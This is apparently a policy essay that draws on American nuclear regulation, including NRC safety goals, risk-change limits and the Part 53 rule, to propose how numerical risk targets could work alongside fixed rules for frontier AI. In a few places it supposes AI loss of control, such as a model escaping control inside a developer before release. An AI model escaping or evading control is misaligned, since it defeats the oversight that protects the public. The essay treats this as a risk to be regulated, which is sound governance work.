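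The substitution also makes safety measures harder to compare. Suppose a developer can fund only one of two improvements. Better screening of users would cut the yearly risk of a misuse catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a better monitor would cut the yearly risk of losing control from 0.02% to 0.01%. Each halves one risk, but screening reduces the total risk by ten times as much. A list of required practices might give them equal weight, or require only the monitor. An estimate of the relative risks would help, even one too rough to verify that a target had been met.

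Fixed rules can also discourage better ideas. Schuett and colleagues note that developers have less reason to invest in new safety practices if the law already prescribes them. Much of the early work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on human feedback, but later research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behavior might work better. A law requiring the older method would have kept developers spending money on it.

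The substitution also removes any level of risk at which a developer must stop. A developer that has installed every required safeguard can continue however high the remaining risk, as it could under an ALARP duty without a ceiling. Kasirzadeh made a related criticism of the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. The policy's levels had no upper limit, although biosafety levels end at four. This could suggest that safeguards will always keep up with more capable models, when nobody knows whether they will.

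Rules also go out of date, and in AI this can happen quickly. A risk target of one in a million a year, by contrast, means the same thing however developers build their models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how OpenAI's o1 models soon undermined the assumption behind that threshold. Those models improved partly by using more computing on each question after training. The small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, but it did better than many larger models at mathematics and programming. In aviation, 20 years passed between the software standard DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, according to Rushby's history.

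The last danger is that people mistake compliance for safety. Rushby cites a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006. It had a safety case, which an independent review found worthless. A complete compliance file could similarly reassure an AI developer's managers and the politicians who might otherwise have asked for more.

Calculated risks can cause the same complacency, as they did with reactors, but events can discredit them. If a company claims a yearly risk of one in a million and a catastrophe follows within ten years, either the claim was wrong or something with a 1 in 100,000 chance has happened, and hardly anyone would believe the company's next estimate. If the company had promised only to follow the rules, the catastrophe would not show that it had broken its promise.

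## Keeping a risk number in use beside the rules

American nuclear regulators have used calculated risks for decades without accepting them as proof that a particular plant is safe. In this approach, called risk-informed regulation, they treat a calculated risk as one input to a decision, alongside deterministic and process requirements. Many of their uses for the number don't depend on verifying it, so an AI regulator could use calculated risks in a similar way.

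### Safety goals as a test of the rules

Early American regulators licensed reactors without saying how much risk was acceptable. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that after the Three Mile Island accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the agency to set numerical goals. In 1983 the NRC adopted a set for a two-year trial. During the trial, the agency still licensed plants solely on compliance with its existing rules, and nobody could litigate the goals in its hearings. The staff compared a few past decisions with what the goals would have suggested and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

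The final policy, issued in August 1986, set two numerical objectives. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst must assume somebody does.

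The corresponding limits are 1 in 2 million per year for a prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for a fatal cancer, which imply background risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. Both limit individual risk, so an AI regulator couldn't copy them directly for catastrophes, where the number of deaths matters.

The NRC decided to compare the objectives with mean estimates of risk, which give a lot of weight to the worst possibilities. If an analyst thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, the mean is about 1 in 2,000. The choice between mean and median matters for AI too, because in the survey of AI researchers that Kauk reported, the mean estimate was more than three times the median.

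The policy did not allow the goals to replace the regulations or serve as the only basis for a licensing decision. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed estimating the risk at a sample of plants and comparing it with the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate. The commissioners supported this. If plants that followed every rule turned out to be riskier than the goals allowed, the NRC would have a reason to change the rules, but the owners would not have broken the law. The goals also shaped the analysis the NRC does before imposing new requirements on existing plants.

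The committee attributed the method's weakness to "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but it still thought the goals would make regulators' decisions more consistent.

The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) extended probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to all the agency's work, as far as the methods and data allowed. Analysts could use it to remove unnecessary requirements or to support new ones. One commenter feared that the policy leaned toward deregulation, while another expected an extra layer of rules. The NRC replied that it wanted PRA to complement its deterministic rules and defense in depth. It also argued that every regulatory approach involves uncertainty, and that PRA often just exposes it. For example, regulators had already made a judgment about probability when they left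 reactor vessel rupture off the traditional rules' list of accidents because they considered it too improbable.

### Limits on changes in risk

A reactor owner may ask to change a licensed plant, for example by testing some valves less often. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) sets out five principles for such requests. The change must comply with current regulations unless the owner requests an exemption. It must preserve defense in depth and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects afterward.

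Only the limit on increased risk comes with numbers:

| Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without asking for the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
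| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For a large release of radioactive material early in an accident, all these figures are ten times lower.

Suppose that testing the valves half as often raises their probability of failure on demand from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The plant needs them once in 2,000 years, and core damage follows if they fail. The yearly increase is

1/2,000 × (1/500 − 1/1,000) = 1 in 2 million.

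This falls in the lowest band. The analyst didn't have to calculate the plant's total risk, so a bad estimate of a fire or earthquake unrelated to these valves wouldn't affect the result. Estimating a change in risk usually involves fewer doubtful assumptions than estimating the total.

The NRC made the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry" because the calculations are too approximate to settle a case near a boundary. It reviews requests more closely as they approach one. But owners who are allowed to approve their own changes don't get this flexibility, and a result above the limit counts as a failure. The distinction is sensible for AI, where developers mostly approve their own releases. A company has an obvious reason to be generous when judging its own product, so it shouldn't have the discretion over a rough number that a regulator can exercise.

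NRC guidance also distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may not know the right value for a failure rate, in which case they can give a range. They may not know which model of an accident is right, in which case they can try other models. Or they may have left something out, such as the influence of a company's organization on safety, which is much harder to measure. An owner can sometimes design a change so that it doesn't affect the parts of the plant that the analysis omits.

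### A new rule without a fixed number

Part 53, which became final in March 2026, is an alternative set of rules for licensing new reactors. Applicants must choose a measure of the plant's overall risk and a level the plant should meet. Earlier drafts included the 1986 health objectives in the rule itself, but the commissioners rejected this in 2024. Under the final rule, the objectives are one acceptable choice, and applicants may propose others.

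In its response to 915 public comments, the NRC (2026) said it made this choice so that the rule would suit many kinds of reactor. Core damage, for example, may have no clear meaning in a reactor that uses molten salt. This is a good reason not to require everyone to calculate the frequency of core damage, but a weaker reason to leave out the health objectives, because a death from radiation means the same thing for any kind of reactor.

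Commenters criticized the compromise for different reasons. One wanted the health objectives restored to put human health above efficiency. Hybrid Power Technologies, which submitted dozens of comments, called the new requirement a "back-door" attempt to bring the objectives back. Another commenter argued that applicants couldn't realistically invent a measure and get it approved within one application, since the existing measures had taken years to develop. The same commenter said that similar applicants might be held to different standards. The NRC replied that the health objectives were still available and that it would publish more guidance.

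The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted to move the overall measure out of the rule and into guidance. The NRC refused because the measure was a foundation of the new framework, but repeated that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) similarly argues that a measure of overall risk can contribute to a finding that the public is adequately protected, but only in combination with other requirements, such as dose limits.

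Many commenters opposed making PRA compulsory, so the final rule allows other systematic risk evaluations, which may supplement or possibly replace a PRA. NRC's *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Framework*, a preliminary draft guide, had already outlined one option under which eligible applicants would not need a PRA. But the NRC refused to let applicants base a whole design on one worst-case accident. Deliberately pessimistic assumptions can show that a dose will stay below a limit, but they can also hide which parts of the plant matter most.

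Romney Duffey, who commented as an individual, raised the objection closest to the AI problem: nobody can independently verify a PRA or check it directly against data. Duffey asked the NRC to say so explicitly. The NRC did not change the rule, answering that applicants must also analyze design-basis accidents deterministically and that engineering judgment would remain important. Applicants also may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or program to handle the whole range of other accidents. These requirements don't refute Duffey's point, but they limit the damage if the calculation is wrong.

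New York's energy research authority objected that the public would see only a summary of each PRA. The NRC agreed that openness was important but said an earlier requirement to submit the full analysis had produced an impractical amount of paperwork. But outsiders who can't examine the assumptions have to trust the applicant and the regulator, which is harder when nobody can check the result against experience.

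The NRC dropped a proposed requirement to study what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant, partly because applicants would already have examined a broad range of accidents. That may save money without reducing safety, but the plant loses a protection if the broad analysis misses something the separate study would have found. In July 2026, the NRC proposed further changes to make Part 53 consistent with its reform of the older licensing rules.

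### Four uses for an unverified number

An AI regulator could start by using a risk target to judge its own rules. It could choose three developers that follow every rule and have an independent team estimate how much risk remains. Such estimates tend to be lower bounds, so they could show that the rules are too weak but not that they are strong enough. Developers would have less reason to distort the figures than under a binding limit, because their permission to operate would not depend directly on the result. They would still prefer to avoid stricter rules, so the team should be independent.

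Rough numbers can also rank safety measures, especially when the same unknown affects all of them. Suppose nobody knows whether 10 or 1,000 people a year will seriously try to use a model to build a weapon. A filter would cut the chance that the model helps each of them from 20% to 10%, while vetting users would cut it to 4%. The filter leaves 2.5 times as much risk as vetting, however many people try. Comparing misuse with loss of control is much less reliable, because the unknown factors are different and don't cancel out. The comparison also goes wrong if analysts make pessimistic assumptions about one danger and realistic ones about the other, which was the NRC's concern about worst-case analyses.

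A third use is to cap the credit a developer can claim. A developer with three safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous request in 100 might multiply the figures and claim that only 1 in a million gets through. The regulator could accept a combined claim no better than 1 in 1,000 until tests showed that the safeguards fail for different reasons, much as British inspectors cap claims for software.

It could also cap the share of the target that any single danger can use. In 1985 the NRC's advisory committee supported the principle that no major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of a numerical objective. If the target for AI catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 per year, a 10% cap would limit each pathway's estimated risk to 1 in 10,000 per year. Six pathways at that level would leave 40% of the target for causes nobody had listed.

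Finally, a rising risk estimate can trigger a review. Suppose a developer's estimate is 1 in 100,000 for one model and 1 in 20,000 for the next. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, but if the same team used the same method, the fivefold increase still suggests that something important has changed. The regulator could require an outside review whenever the estimate triples. It should measure the increase from a fixed baseline, because otherwise a developer could double the risk with every release and never face a review.

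The proposed version of Part 53 had a trigger of this kind, which required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced a safety margin by 25%. Duffey warned that a fixed figure could influence how much margin designers initially claimed. The NRC removed the figure from the rule and left the matter to guidance. An AI developer could similarly respond to a trigger by starting with an inflated estimate or avoiding research that might raise it. Required updates make the second tactic harder. Part 53 requires reactor owners to update their risk analyses at least every five years, despite complaints that the deadline was arbitrary. AI developers would have to update theirs with every major model.

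### From a risk limit to a test score

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, is the best-known proposal for combining the two approaches. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

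In an example with invented figures, a company decides that its model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage. It estimates that ten criminal groups will each attempt one such attack a year, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. Experts then judge what score on a hacking test corresponds to that much help, and the company sets its capability threshold somewhat below that score. After that, testers only have to measure the model's score.

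The last translation is the weakest step, because nobody has good data on how test scores relate to successful attacks. But writing down the assumptions shows when the threshold needs to change. If 100 groups turn out to be attempting attacks, each can receive only a tenth as much help, so the threshold should be lowered.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk. They say the thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

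*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to safeguards. A company states how much risk it will tolerate, then translates that into pairs of measurable thresholds. In each pair, one threshold marks a level of danger, such as a test score, and the other sets how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that level. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and the company tolerates 0.05 points. The safeguards must then remove 99% of the added risk, so a promise to add "appropriate" protection would not be enough. Under the framework, companies should also do much of this work before the final training run, when plans are easier to change.

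SaferAI's December 2025 assessment used the same four areas as this framework. Companies scored low on risk tolerance, which shows that they had adopted little of the approach. The EU code allows this approach but doesn't require it. Researchers have started building the models needed for the translation, including the cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues.

### Terms for a temporary substitution

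A legislature could use design rules and required practices for now while keeping a risk target in law. It would have to specify the target's remaining legal effect. Failing to prove that the risk is below the target would not be an offense, since nobody can prove this, but evidence that the risk is above it would require the regulator to act.

Whether the regulator acts can depend on how it summarizes the evidence. Suppose the target is Russell's one in a hundred million a year for loss of control. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true yearly risk is 1% puts the mean at 1 in 100,000 or more, which is at least 1,000 times the target. If the regulator followed the NRC and used the mean, it would have to act at once. If it acted only when the lowest expert estimate exceeded the target, it might never act, because some experts put the risk at zero. The law therefore has to specify in advance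 which summary the regulator will use and how it will respond. One option is an interim limit on the mean that is looser than the final target and tightens on set dates, but never falls below the smallest risk the estimates can distinguish.

The substitution also needs an expiry date. Even two years, the length of the NRC's first trial, would span several generations of AI models. At the review, the regulator would compare its decisions with those it would have made under the target, as the NRC's staff did. The law should also say what happens if legislators do not act by that date. Developers who like the rules have good reason to delay the review if the rules continue by default, but would have a reason to help produce the missing evidence if they stood to lose permission to release more capable models.

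In the meantime, the regulator should use the pessimistic end of the credible estimates to set limits on exposure. If each of eight developers poses an independent 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is about 15% over two years, and renewing the arrangement for another two would raise it to about 27%. Since inspectors can't rule out a catastrophe, the limits have to make one less likely, for example by keeping the most capable models out of power grids and weapons laboratories or restricting how much they can do unsupervised. The limits have to apply inside AI companies too, because a model could escape control before its release.

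The law should also describe the evidence that would give the number more authority. One test is whether a method can predict countable events. Before each release, risk analysts could forecast the number of serious incidents in the following year, and the regulator could compare the forecasts with what happened. A second test is whether separate teams reach similar estimates without seeing one another's work, although they might agree because they made the same mistake. The third requirement, and the hardest to meet, is an upper bound on the risk that allows for causes nobody has listed.

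A method could pass the first test and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, so a regulator could bring the number back in stages. It might first accept the number as a binding limit for common cybercrime, where data accumulate quickly. For loss of control, it might continue to use the number only for ranking and triggers.

For some dangers, the evidence needed to verify a risk target may never become available. The NRC's safety goals are 40 years old, and the agency still can't base a licensing decision on them alone. Reactor regulators could accept that partly because they could rely on physical limits and a long operating record. A legislature regulating AI without either should have to vote each time it extends the use of rules in place of a risk target, and publish its best estimate of the risk the public will bear until the next vote.
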